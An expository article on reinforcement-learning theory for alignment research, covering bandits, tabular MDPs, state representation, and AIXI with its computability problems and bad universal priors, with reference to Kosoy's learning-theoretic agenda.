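# Learning models between toy settings and AIXI: what alignment theory needs

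## Background: what a model of learning is and why alignment theory wants one

A model of learning is a mathematical description of an agent that acts in a world it does not fully know and improves with experience. The theorist specifies what the agent can do, what it can observe and what counts as success, then proves how well a given learning method must perform. Most such theorems concern very small worlds, such as a choice among a few options or a system with only a few possible states. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is at the other extreme. It maximises expected reward over every environment that a computer program could generate, and no computer can run it. Both kinds of model matter to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of these researchers hope to prove, before anyone switches on a powerful AI system, that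 it will behave well.

### The agent and its environment

In all these models, the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward (a number that measures how well things are going). The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. Formally, an environment is a rule that takes a history and a new action and gives the probability of each possible response.

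*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) illustrates the loop with a bird that faces three levers. When the bird steps on a lever, a hidden mechanism either releases seeds, with a fixed probability for that lever, or does nothing. The actions are the three levers, and the reward can be 1 for seeds and 0 for none.

A policy is a rule that assigns to every possible history an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. "Always step on lever 3" is a policy. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and responses. These probabilities in turn determine the expected reward. If the loop never ends, theorists usually multiply the reward at step *t* by γ^*t*, with γ a little below 1, to keep the total finite. The closer γ is to 1, the more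 weight the agent gives to later rewards.

The bird does not know the probabilities, so it starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible. Suppose it assumes that each lever is either good (gives seeds 80% of the time) or bad (20%). Three levers then make eight hypotheses. If one of the eight matches the real mechanism, the learning problem is realizable. If lever 2 actually gives seeds half the time, the problem is nonrealizable, and the bird cannot learn that lever's true probability however often it steps on the levers, because none of its hypotheses includes it.

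A prior is the set of weights that the agent gives to its hypotheses before it sees any data. If the bird weights all eight hypotheses equally, each lever has an even chance of being good, and a first step on any of them brings seeds with probability 0.5. If lever 1 brings seeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is a good lever from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of seeds on the next try to 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If it fails, the chance on the next try falls to 0.32.

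The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior. For a bird with only two steps, this policy is to try any lever, then stay with it if it gives a seed and switch if it doesn't. The bird earns 1.09 seeds on average, compared with exactly 1 if it settles on a lever in advance, so learning adds 0.09 seeds over the two steps.

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not knowing the true environment from the start. Suppose only lever 1 is good. A bird that knew this would expect 1.6 seeds from two steps. The Bayes-optimal bird expects 1.48 if it happens to begin with lever 1, so its regret is 0.12. If only lever 3 is good and the bird tries the levers in order, its regret is 1.2. The average over all eight hypotheses is 0.36, which theorists call the Bayesian regret. In longer problems, they mostly care about how fast total regret grows. If it grows more slowly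 than the number of steps, the regret per step shrinks towards zero, which means the agent has learned what it needed to.

A Bayes-optimal agent can still have high regret, and much of the later argument about AIXI depends on this. Bayes-optimality means doing well on average across the worlds in the agent's prior, whereas a regret bound, where one exists, holds in whichever world is real. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the difference with an example from Hutter. In one world, going left at the first step leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. In a second world, the directions are swapped. If the prior gives the first world a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.6, the Bayes-optimal agent goes right. If the first world is the real one, the agent then suffers the largest possible regret, because hell is a trap,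 a state with lasting losses that no later action can reverse. No other policy avoids the problem, because any policy that does well in one world does badly in the other.

### Bandits, MDPs and POMDPs

The bird's levers form a bandit, the simplest problem in the family, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a doctor as its running example, which can be extended to the harder problems.

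A doctor treats a stream of similar patients, each with the same short illness. The doctor gives each patient one of three drugs and sees whether the patient recovers. What one patient takes has no effect on the next. This is a bandit problem. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), notes on a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade, describes a bandit as reinforcement learning in which the environment resets after every step.

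Even this is harder than ordinary prediction, because the doctor never sees what the other two drugs would have done. Foster and Rakhlin give an example in which one option always pays ½ and the other pays 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing. Suppose a learner tries each option once and then always picks the one with the better average. One time in four, the second option pays nothing on its only trial, and the learner never tries it again. It then loses a quarter of a point per round on average. To avoid this, the learner has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse in order to find out more about it.

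Suppose the doctor now treats one patient through a long illness. This month's dose changes next month's condition, and a drug that brings quick relief may leave the patient weaker later. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state, here the patient's condition, which the actions alter. In the standard definition, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what comes next, so the doctor can ignore how the patient got there. But the doctor now has to plan and work out which of many past doses led to a recovery. When the set of states is finite and the agent learns about each one separately, the problem is a tabular MDP.

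In real medicine the patient's condition is usually hidden. The doctor sees a temperature and a blood count, and two patients with the same fever may have different diseases. This is a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state without revealing it. The agent now needs memory, since last week's symptoms may tell the two diseases apart. It also needs actions whose only use is to gather information, such as ordering a scan.

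Any environment counts as an MDP if its state is the whole history, as *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* proves for finite sets of actions and observations. But a history only gets longer, so the agent never visits the same state twice, and a method that learns about each state separately learns nothing. Useful theorems therefore come from additional assumptions, such as a small number of states.

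### Expressing, learning and computing

That trick works for description but not for learning, and discussions of general intelligence often conflate the two. There are three questions to ask about any model of learning. Does its class contain a hypothesis that describes the world well (expressiveness)? Can an agent learn the right hypothesis from a realistic amount of experience (sample complexity)? Can a computer do the work in reasonable time (computational complexity)?

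The obvious way to express more is to enlarge the hypothesis class, and this takes less extra data than one might expect. Foster and Rakhlin review the standard result for passive prediction, where a learner receives examples and does not act. If the class contains *N* functions and the problem is realizable, the squared error after *T* examples shrinks roughly as log *N* / *T*. Because of the logarithm, a class of 2^1000 functions needs only about a hundred times as much data as a class of 2^10. The class must still be restricted, because without any limit the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of possible inputs, and the learner can only memorise.

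A learner that needs little data may still need too much computing time. A machine that tested 2^1000 functions one after another would never finish. Sometimes the structure of the problem makes a faster search possible. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who has worked on much of this subject, said in an interview with Will Petillo that the number of possible MDPs with *n* states is exponentially large in *n*, yet efficient algorithms find the right one. With AIXI, the difficulty is in running each hypothesis, which can be any computer program. Some programs take an absurdly long time to run, others never stop, and no general procedure can determine which ones will stop.

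Even when a neural network can represent exactly the right model, finding that model can take too much computing time. Kosoy told Petillo of impossibility results showing that no feasible algorithm can do it for arbitrary data generated by such a model. Trained networks often succeed anyway, presumably because real-world data have some property that nobody has yet described mathematically.

When an agent chooses its own actions, the size of the hypothesis class no longer determines even how much data it needs, because the right way to explore depends on how the hypotheses differ. Foster and Rakhlin consider the theory essentially complete for some problems with one decision per round, but still being developed for problems that unfold over many steps. Their book is about how many interactions a problem requires, and they say it does not treat computational complexity in reinforcement learning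 systematically. A theorem that guarantees learning from few interactions may therefore rely on a calculation that no machine could carry out.

### Why alignment theorists want such a model

Kosoy's research programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents, which Kosoy defines as systems that have goals, learn sophisticated models of the world and use them to make long-term plans. The programme focuses on agents because the danger it addresses is an AI system that plans competently towards goals nobody wanted. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of the programme, gives several reasons why alignment needs such a theory.

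One reason to want a precise model is that it makes it possible to prove that a particular design is aligned, or at least to state a conjecture with strong evidence behind it, as in much of cryptography. Any remaining doubt is then about a list of explicit assumptions. Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a chain of informal steps, any of which may hide an assumption. If a safety plan relies on an AI system learning what people value, someone has to show that the system can learn this from the available evidence in a practical amount of time. Regret and sample complexity are directly useful for showing this. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's funding proposal for a small research group, also lists as a goal formal proofs that alignment methods work "under clear, well-defined assumptions".

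The value of such a proof depends on whether its assumptions hold for the machine people actually build, and mathematics alone cannot settle that. Kosoy concedes this, noting that a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. Checking the assumptions may take physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

Another reason to want a model of learning is that experiments need a theory to explain why a result should carry over to a larger system or a new design. Petillo asked Kosoy why researchers shouldn't just study the systems people already use, look for patterns, and revise the theory when new data contradict it. Kosoy answered that a trend measured on today's systems may break at some threshold that the trend gives no sign of, or engineers may switch to a different algorithm. By the time the break appears in the data, it may be too late to act on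 it.

This seems right as a criticism of relying on trends alone, but it does not show that theory will do better. A theory can support an extrapolation only if its assumptions cover the new system as well as the old one. Kosoy told Petillo that theory and experiment should inform each other, and that theory has fallen behind. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expresses fair optimism that the programme leads to a solution, but much less confidence that the solution will arrive soon enough.

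The remaining reason depends least on the mathematics. Kosoy expects a theory of agents to supply a vocabulary that helps people reason, much as engine designers reason better if they know what heat, work, temperature and entropy are, even when they calculate nothing. The heaven-and-hell example does this on a small scale, since anyone who has followed it will ask whether a proposed AI system can safely learn by trial and error, a question that is easy to miss without the idea of a trap. A theory could provide this benefit even if none of its theorems applied exactly to a real system, though the benefit is also the hardest to measure.

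*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also calls for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest present-day hardware, rather than about "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors", which are idealised predictors that weight every program by its simplicity. It proposes searching for a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and still allows planning in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description. The agenda cites Kosoy's work for this problem, so it is better read as an endorsement of that work than as an independent diagnosis.

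The models of learning with usable theorems, such as MDPs with few states, are too small, or as Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, "not rich enough to capture sophisticated models of the real world". No computer can run the general model, AIXI, so alignment theorists want a model between the two.

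## Bandits and tabular decision processes: what is proved and what is left out

Linear bandits and tabular MDPs are among the best-understood models in which an agent chooses its own actions. For both, theorists have proved upper bounds on the regret of particular algorithms and lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm. These bounds make it easy to calculate how large an environment the algorithms can handle.

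### Learning a linear bandit

In a linear bandit, each action is described by *d* known numbers, called its features. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights the learner does not know. Suppose the doctor from the previous section can prescribe any mixture of ten ingredients, each of which helps or harms in proportion to its dose. There are infinitely many mixtures but only ten unknown weights, so the doctor can learn something about untried mixtures from one patient's response.

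The standard algorithm is OFUL, which comes from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) and follows the principle of "optimism in the face of uncertainty". In each round it estimates the weights by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights. It then draws a confidence region around the estimate, an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that past actions have tested often and wide in the others. Among all pairs of an available action and a set of weights inside the ellipsoid, the algorithm finds the one with the highest predicted reward and takes that action.

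The doctor therefore prescribes a mixture only if it would be the best one under some plausible set of weights. If the mixture works as well as those weights predict, the doctor loses nothing by choosing it. Otherwise, the disappointing response shrinks the region of plausible weights in the direction where it was too wide.

The confidence region is hard to construct correctly because the learner chooses each action based on earlier results. Its data are therefore not independent samples, and textbook confidence intervals don't apply. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, several earlier papers made mistakes in this step.

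Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound after *T* rounds is *d*√*T*, the product of √*d* and √(*dT*). The true weights and the optimistic ones both lie in the confidence region, so the regret in any round is at most the region's width in the direction of the chosen action. The √*d* comes from the region's radius, because errors in *d* separate weights add up. The √(*dT*) comes from the time it takes to test every direction. Uncertainty about a single number shrinks as 1/√*t* with the number of trials *t*, and these terms add up to about √*T* over *T* trials. With *d* directions and *T*/*d* trials for each, the sum is *d*·√(*T*/*d*), or √(*dT*).

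For ten ingredients and 10,000 patients, *d*√*T* is 1,000, or 0.1 per patient, regardless of the number of possible mixtures. After a million patients, it is 0.01 per patient.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) proves a lower bound that also grows as *d*√*T* over long runs when the available actions form an ellipsoid, and gives a fast algorithm that matches it up to a constant factor. A learner can do better only if it knows more about the problem. For instance, if only *s* of the *d* weights are nonzero, regret can fall to about √(*sdT*). *Structured Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2016) extends this result to other kinds of structure.

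These bounds are stated in rounds and don't cover computing time. The joint search over actions and weights can be very hard even in this simple model. *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) showed that for some ordinary-looking convex sets of actions, no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The paper also gave efficient methods for ellipsoids centred on zero.

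### Learning a table of states

The best-known optimistic algorithm for tabular MDPs is UCRL2, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010). The learner knows the *S* states and *A* actions but not the rewards or transition probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted, and the benchmark is the average reward of the best policy.

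For every pair of a state and an action, UCRL2 records how often it has tried the pair, what reward followed and where the action led. Confidence intervals around these frequencies and rewards define a set of plausible MDPs. The algorithm finds the plausible MDP that allows the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it. It recalculates the policy once it has tried some pair as often under the current policy as in all earlier steps. In the tabular setting, this optimistic search takes little computation. It works like ordinary planning, plus a step that shifts as much probability as the data allow towards the most valuable state.

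Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after *T* steps is at most

34 · *D* · *S* · √(*A* · *T* · log(*T*/δ)).

The diameter *D* of the MDP is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest.

The diameter appears because a mistake in an MDP can reduce the agent's reward on later steps too. A bad choice may leave the agent in low-value states, and it may need up to *D* steps to get back. The proof uses this to show that the values of two states differ by at most *D*. If the gap were larger, an agent in the worse state could travel to the better one and lose at most *D* on the way, so the worse state would be worth more than assumed, which is a contradiction. So if the learner misplaces one per cent of the probability over where an action leads, it loses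 at most *D*/100 in value each time it takes that action.

The rest of the formula comes from the size of the table. The learner has to estimate a probability distribution over *S* possible next states for each of the table's *S*·*A* pairs. After *N* trials of a pair, the error in its distribution is about √(*S*/*N*). These errors sum to about *S*√(*AT*) over *T* steps and all the pairs, and multiplying by *D* gives the bound.

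Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there is some MDP on which its regret is at least 0.015·√(*DSAT*). UCRL2's guarantee is larger than this lower bound by a factor of about √(*DS*), which left open whether a better algorithm was possible. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that achieves the best possible rate without advance knowledge of the MDP. Its regret grows as √(*HSAT*), where *H* is the largest difference in long-run reward between two starting states. *H* is never larger than *D* and can be far smaller.

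Their theorem has a second term, however, which grows more slowly with *T* but much faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is larger until *T* reaches *H*^10·*S*^40·*A*^20, which is about 10^49 steps with ten states, two actions and *H* = 2. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the proof does not establish that.

### A world of twenty objects

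*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a count of states to show why tables cannot describe a realistic world. If a world contains *n* objects and each can be in *m* conditions, the world has *m*^*n* states. A workshop with 20 machines, each in one of ten conditions, has 10^20 states.

Since no reward exceeds 1, regret cannot exceed *T*, so a regret bound is informative only when it is below *T*. The expression *D*·*S*·√(*AT*) is below *T* only when *T* is greater than *D*²*S*²*A*. Jaksch and colleagues state a version of this as a corollary, that the average regret per step falls to ε after about *D*²*S*²*A*/ε² steps, multiplied by a constant and a logarithm. For the workshop, *S*² alone is 10^40, whereas a computer that had made a billion decisions a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26.

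If there are ten actions, just trying each of them once in every state takes 10^21 steps, or about 32,000 years at a billion steps a second, so a sharper proof would not make the tabular learner practical. Learning takes this long because the hypothesis class lets each state behave independently of the others. Suppose machine 3 overheats whenever it runs without oil. The tabular learner has to discover this again for each of the 10^19 combinations of the other machines' conditions.

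If the machines do not affect one another, a learner that knows this can model each one separately. It needs one distribution over ten outcomes for each combination of machine, condition and action, or 2,000 distributions in total. The workshop is easy to learn in this form, and Kosoy concludes that any realistic algorithm has to exploit some structure of this kind in its environment.

### Kosoy's three shortcomings

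Kosoy acknowledges that some priors allow nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour in polynomial time, at least in the long run. These include priors over MDPs with few states and some extensions, such as priors over MDPs whose dynamics are linear in known features. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three shortcomings that these priors share.

The theorems exclude traps because they require a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Kosoy's counterexample is jumping off a cliff, since the agent can't get back. One such trap makes the diameter infinite, so the regret bound for UCRL2 is infinite too and guarantees nothing. Boone and Zhang relax the condition slightly by allowing states that the agent will eventually leave for good whatever it does, but every remaining state must still be reachable from every other.

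With the condition in place, theorists can prove results well beyond the tabular case. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents a theorem that an agent can learn any class of POMDPs with finitely many hidden states, provided it can always get from each state to every other. But "learn" here means only that regret tends to zero as the agent gives increasing weight to the future, and the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

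Kosoy also objects that these priors usually contain no form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. UCRL2 has no prior, but it illustrates the problem. Its set of plausible MDPs contains every table that fits the counts, and a table in which all 20 machines obey one simple rule has no advantage over a table of arbitrary numbers. A mechanic who had seen 19 identical machines overheat without oil would expect the same of the twentieth, but the tabular learner doesn't generalize from the 19 machines to the twentieth.

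Kosoy also objects that the priors are too poor to contain sophisticated models of the world. A learner can handle only a small number of states, which is too few to model the workshop's 20 machines, let alone the people who run them.

The last two complaints are closely connected, because a learner can handle a rich hypothesis class more easily if it favours the simple hypotheses in it. Kosoy's frugal universal prior is meant to combine a rich class with this preference for simplicity. Traps are a separate problem, which a richer class would not solve and might well make worse.

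### Where the states come from

Tabular theorems also assume a list of states and an agent that can see which one it is in. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as standard that the environment defines the states and the agent observes them directly. A robot with a camera has only its history of images, which never repeats, rather than a list of states.

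The robot therefore has to group histories, and a careless grouping destroys the Markov property that the theorems need. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of an MDP in which states 2a and 2b lead to states 3 and 4 respectively. If the agent merges 2a and 2b, the next state depends on how the agent reached the merged state.

Designers usually choose the states by hand. In *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, Hutter (2008) called this "an art performed by human designers" and proposed a way to automate it. The agent looks for a map, Φ, that turns any history into one of a modest number of states. In chess against a fixed opponent, the current board is enough. For a moving object in classical physics, the last two positions are enough because they give its speed. For a bandit, the agent can keep a tally of past outcomes.

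Hutter scores each candidate map by the number of bits needed to write down the sequence of states, given the actions, plus the number needed to write down the rewards, given the states. The map with the lowest total is best. If a map keeps too little of the history, the rewards look random and take many bits. If it keeps too much, there are more states and transition probabilities to record. The score leaves out the camera images, so the robot never has to predict every pixel.

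Hutter's worked example has a single action. Each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so the right state is the last two flips. By Hutter's formulas, the cost for a record of 100 flips is as follows:

| Flips remembered | Approximate cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 210 |
| 1 | 223 |
| 2 | 156 |
| 3 | 246 |

The criterion selects the right memory length by a form of Occam's razor. Once the agent has a good map, it treats the result as an ordinary MDP and explores it optimistically. Hutter left open how to generate good candidate maps, how to search among them, and whether the criterion was the right one.

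*Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) reports the first experiments. The maps were context trees, which use more of the recent history in some situations than in others. The method beat two older algorithms and was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable approximation to AIXI that averages over all context trees up to a chosen depth. It needed less time and memory than MC-AIXI-CTW.

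Other researchers studied what an agent could guarantee given a finite set of candidate maps. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gave the first regret bound, which grew as *T*^(2/3). *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) improved this to √*T*. Its algorithm treats every map as though it produced an MDP, estimates an optimistic reward for each, subtracts a penalty for complexity and follows the map with the highest score. It drops a map when the rewards received fall too far below the estimate, so a wrong map can stay in use as long as the rewards are good enough.

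This result has two serious limits. First, at least one map must produce an exact MDP, although *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) later relaxed this to an approximate MDP. Second, regret grows with the square root of the number of maps. There are 2^32 ways to sort the last five binary observations into two states, which gives a square root of about 65,000. In passive prediction, regret would grow with the logarithm instead, which is 32. Maillard and colleagues think logarithmic growth may be achievable here too if experience gathered under one map can help to evaluate the others, but they doubt that it always can.

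Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, then showed that the states need not form an MDP at all. It is enough to group histories in which each action has nearly the same value, meaning the expected future reward if the agent takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. The best policy for a suitable MDP on these groups is then close to optimal in the original environment. The number of groups has a limit that holds for every environment, however complicated:

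(3 / (ε(1 − γ)³))^*A*,

where ε is the loss in value that the agent is willing to accept and γ is the discount factor. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the limit is nine million. A workshop with 10^20 states and two actions would need no more than that.

Finding the groups is difficult because the map depends on the optimal values, and, as Hutter points out, an agent that knew those would already know what to do. The theorem is useful only if the agent starts with a set of maps that includes a good one and can learn which one it is. Hutter sketched a method for learning this but did not complete it.

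Agents commonly learn a state from which they can predict their next observations. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that accurate prediction may require a needlessly large state, and instead trains the state and the policy together to maximise reward. This worked better than the predictive methods in its experiments. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and restricts the agent to a very small number of abstract states. The agent can no longer predict some quantities precisely, but it may handle larger and more complex tasks than those it trained on.

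## AIXI: complete generality that cannot be computed

Every method for finding states starts from something a designer chose, such as a list of candidate maps. AIXI needs no such list, because its state is the whole history and its hypotheses are all computable environments. Hutter (2003) defined AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, with sequential decision theory.

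### The Solomonoff prior

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior gives each ℓ-bit program for this machine a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A ten-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit program gets about one in a million. To predict the next symbol of a sequence, Solomonoff's method drops every program whose output contradicts the data so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

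Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, explain why this works. Suppose a random process with a description of *s* bits generates the data. The mixture includes this process with a weight of about 2^−*s*, so it gives any sequence at least about 2^−*s* times the probability that the process gives it. The base-2 logarithm of the mixture's probability is therefore at most about *s* below that of the true probability, however long the sequence gets. This gap is the sum of the errors in the individual predictions, so in a long sequence most of the errors must be small. Ignoring constants, the predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones on most steps once the sequence is much longer than *s*/ε². For a 1,000-bit process and an ε of 0.1, *s*/ε² is 100,000 symbols.

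### From prediction to action

To get an agent, Hutter let the programs take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum runs over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ. It is easiest to read the formula from right to left:

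- q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits and 2^−ℓ(q) is its weight.
- U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) is the output of the universal machine U when it runs q on the agent's actions. The condition on q keeps only programs that reproduce the entire past and one imagined future.
- The square bracket is the total reward in that future, from the present step t to m steps ahead.
- Each Σ over an observation o and a reward r adds up the possible responses to an action.
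- Each max assumes that the agent will choose the best action at that later step, given what it will have seen by then.
- The argmax picks the action to take now.

Theorists call this alternation of best choices and averages expectimax. The programs in this formula are deterministic, but *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives an equivalent form that covers random environments directly. Each hypothesis is then a probability distribution ρ with weight 2^−K(ρ). K(ρ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ρ, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

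A small example shows the formula at work. Suppose a bird has two levers and two steps left, and only three programs exist:

| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 4/32 | 1 seed | nothing |
| B | 4 bits | 2/32 | 1 seed | 2 seeds |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 seed | 2 seeds the first time, 3 the second |

If the bird steps on the left lever, it gets one seed under every program and learns nothing. Its best second step is onto the left lever again, which gives a weighted total of 2 × 7/32, or 14/32.

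If the bird starts with the right lever and gets nothing, only A remains possible. The bird then switches to the left lever and earns one seed, which adds 1 × 4/32 to the total. If two seeds appear, B and C remain possible, and the bird stays on the right lever. It earns four seeds in all under B and five under C, which adds 4 × 2/32 + 5 × 1/32, or 13/32. The total for starting on the right is 17/32. Dividing by the combined weight of 7/32 gives 2.43 expected seeds, against 2 for starting on the left, so AIXI steps on the right lever.

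With only one step left, the left lever would be better, by 7/32 to 6/32. The bird explores only because it has time to use what it learns. The full calculation also includes infinitely many other programs, such as one in which the right lever gives nothing until the fiftieth try. These programs are longer, so they get less weight, but AIXI never rules one out without testing it.

Hutter proved that AIXI needs little data to predict well. In Veness and colleagues' version of the theorem, the expected squared errors over the agent's whole life add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2, where μ is the true environment and K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest description. If that length is 1,000 bits, the limit is 693, even over a billion steps.

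The bound does not count computing time, and Hutter calls this separation one of the key insights behind the theory. For example, an eavesdropper can break RSA, a widely used encryption system, by finding the prime factors of a large public number. "Factor the number, then decrypt" is a short rule, so AIXI needs few examples to learn it, even though following the rule could take more time than any practical computer has.

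### Why no computer can run it

To evaluate the formula, a computer must determine which programs reproduce the history. It can never finish this check, because it cannot always distinguish a slow program from one that will never stop.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had described it that way. If it were, some algorithm could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. One difficulty is that when two actions are equally good, which one has the higher estimated value can keep changing as the estimates improve. Leike and Hutter did find a limit-computable version that accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best.

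Removing the programs that never finish would not make AIXI practical, because the rest have no limit on their running time. A short program can count to 10^(10^10) before it prints each observation, and the Solomonoff prior still gives it a high weight because the weight depends only on the program's length. Even if AIXI had the right program, computing the first prediction could take too long.

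### Bad choices of machine

The formula also depends on the universal machine U, which is like a programming language in that a program that is short in one may be long in another. The choice of machine matters little for prediction. If a translator of *c* bits lets one machine run another's programs, switching machines adds only about *c* bits to the limit on total error. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no similar limit on how much switching machines can affect AIXI.

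Their first example is an agent that has two actions and lives for *m* steps. They build a machine on which every program starts with *m* extra bits. If the *k*-th of these bits is 1, the machine swaps the agent's *k*-th action for the other one before passing it on. For every program in which one action is good, there is an equally long program in which the other is good. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

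The second example, called the dogmatic prior, also works for agents with no fixed lifetime. It starts with any computable policy, however bad, and adds an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. This environment has a weight of 1/2, and the usual mixture has a weight of ε/2.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and values run from 0 to 1. The agent is then about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell, so deviating is worth at most 0.0099. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. More experience does not help, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until the agent deviates. The agent therefore never learns that there is no trap, whereas in the heaven-and-hell example the trap was real and the agent could not avoid the risk.

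On a task that pays 1 for each bit predicted correctly, a policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior therefore does worse than guessing by coin toss. Yet the machine behind this prior differs little from an ordinary one, since for an ε of 0.01, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run on it. In pure prediction, those bits would raise the limit on total squared error by about five.

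AIXI had another apparent guarantee, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Their proof considers two policies, X and Y, that act differently after some history. X does better than Y in an environment that replays that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent does what X does and 0 forever if it does anything else. Y therefore can't do at least as well as X in every environment.

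This matters less if bad machines are rare. Leike and Hutter call theirs unnatural, and they do not show that an ordinary programming language would make AIXI behave this way. But nobody has found a definition of a natural machine that would settle which one to use. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", one that defines a different agent for each choice of machine.

One positive result is that, for every machine, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what rewards other actions would have brought. A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum post about these results, proposed a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent and makes it try different actions. This would correct an agent's false belief that other actions lead to hell, but the operator would have to know that the belief was false.

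### AIXItl and the speed prior

Hutter's first idea for a computable version was to average only over environment programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps, then plan by brute force. He dismissed it as practically useless. In chess, for example, it guarantees only that the agent plays at least as well as any program that checks all lines of play, and such a program plays very badly under a realistic time limit.

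AIXItl searches over policies instead. Each candidate program must output an action along with a claim about how much reward it expects. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. It goes through all possible mathematical proofs up to a chosen length and keeps each program that one of them shows never to overstate its expected reward.
2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for up to *t* steps and takes the action with the highest claim.

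Without the check in step 1, a program could win every time by claiming an enormous reward. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good, measured by these claims, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that its claims are justified. The result does not cover programs that act well but lack such a proof.

Choosing each action takes about *t* · 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 100 bits, the length of less than 13 characters of ordinary text, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would take about 40,000 years to run each of them for one step. If each program runs for a billion steps, one action takes about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Hutter notes that the one-off search through proofs takes far longer still, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

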